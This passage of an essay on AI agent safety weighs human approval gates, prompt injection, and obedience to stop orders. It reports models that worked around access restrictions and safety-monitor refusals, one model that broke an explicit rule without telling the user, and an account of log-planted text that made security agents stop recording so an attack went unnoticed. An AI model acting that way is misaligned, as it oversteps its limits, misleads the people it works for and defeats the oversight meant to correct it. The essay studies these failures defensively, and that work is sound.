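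How much human review helps depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who reads only the final reply would miss most of the successful attacks in the competition, because those attacks had to leave no trace in it. Requiring approval before an action is more promising. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and measured how often they caused unintended outcomes. With a rule for when the model should ask the user first, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. But the model has to apply this rule, so an attack that takes control of the model might also stop it from asking. A payment system that requires a person's approval doesn't rely on the model to ask.

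Given these replies, the argument is strongest for agents that read text from strangers and can take irreversible actions without approval. It is weak for agents that only need a lot of help from people they have good reason to trust.

### When the message is "stop"

If developers respond by training agents to give less weight to what they are told, the agents may also ignore a legitimate order to stop. The language model trained only to resist persuasion had a similar problem, as it almost stopped accepting correct answers.

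OpenAI has tested how models react to barriers in ordinary office work, such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task, against the spirit of the restriction, in 64% of runs. Astra did so in 19%. When a safety monitor had just refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

Astra was better than Sol at both resisting planted commands and respecting restrictions, so one model can improve on both. The models differ in many ways, though, so the comparison doesn't show how training against planted commands affected obedience. In Anthropic's results, Opus 5 resisted planted commands far better than Opus 4.8, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often, and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

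Anthropic also found the model trying to bypass safety checks or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, an automatic check mistakenly blocked an early version of Opus 5. The model ran the check itself to find out what had triggered it, then worked around the trigger. In another, a near-final version had clear instructions not to use a certain method to fetch web pages. It recalled the rule, argued that applying it here would be absurd, and used the method without telling the user.

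The block in the first case was a mistake, so the model was right that it had done nothing forbidden. But if a model obeys only the stops it agrees with, those stops give no protection when its judgement is wrong. Milli and colleagues concluded from a formal analysis of human orders that it is better to err on the side of obedience, and their advice makes most sense here.

Developers don't have to trust all language equally to follow that advice, because the costs of a mistake usually differ. Suppose a needless pause costs an office agent's owner £50 in lost time, while carrying on after a genuine warning costs £5,000. Let g be the probability that a stop order is genuine. Obeying is better when

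g × 5,000 > (1 − g) × 50

This holds whenever g is above about 1%. Suppose instead that the message is an order to pay. Paying on a false order costs £5,000, and ignoring a genuine one costs £50 in delay, so the agent should pay only if g is above about 99%. If the message is as likely to be false as genuine, the agent should obey an order to stop but refuse an order to pay.

Obeying a false order to stop usually does less harm than obeying a false order to act, because somebody can restart a paused task, while a payment or a deletion may be impossible to undo. An attacker who can send orders to act can also choose the most damaging action the agent's permissions allow, but one who can only send orders to stop can only pause the task.

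Attackers sometimes want an agent to pause. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a second-hand account by Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point, about a firm he doesn't name. The firm used AI agents to read its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders planted text in the logs that told the agents to stop recording their activity for ten minutes. The agents obeyed, and the attack went unnoticed. Another planted message then told the agents to return to normal.

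A drone in mid-air or a car on a motorway can't just freeze, so "stop" has to mean a safe state that the designer chose in advance, such as landing or pulling over. For an agent that watches for intruders, the safe state may be to keep recording and call a person. False stops can also add up, since a hundred at £50 each cost as much as one false payment of £5,000. A designer might let anyone pause a household robot for a minute, but let only its owner pause it for an hour.

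A stop command can also be sent without language, such as through a physical switch, so that an agent's distrust of text doesn't affect it. But a switch can't convey a correction like "Put that bottle back and take the other one." Because this correction tells the robot to act, obeying it is riskier than obeying a stop. While the robot is unsure, it can lower its arm and ask.
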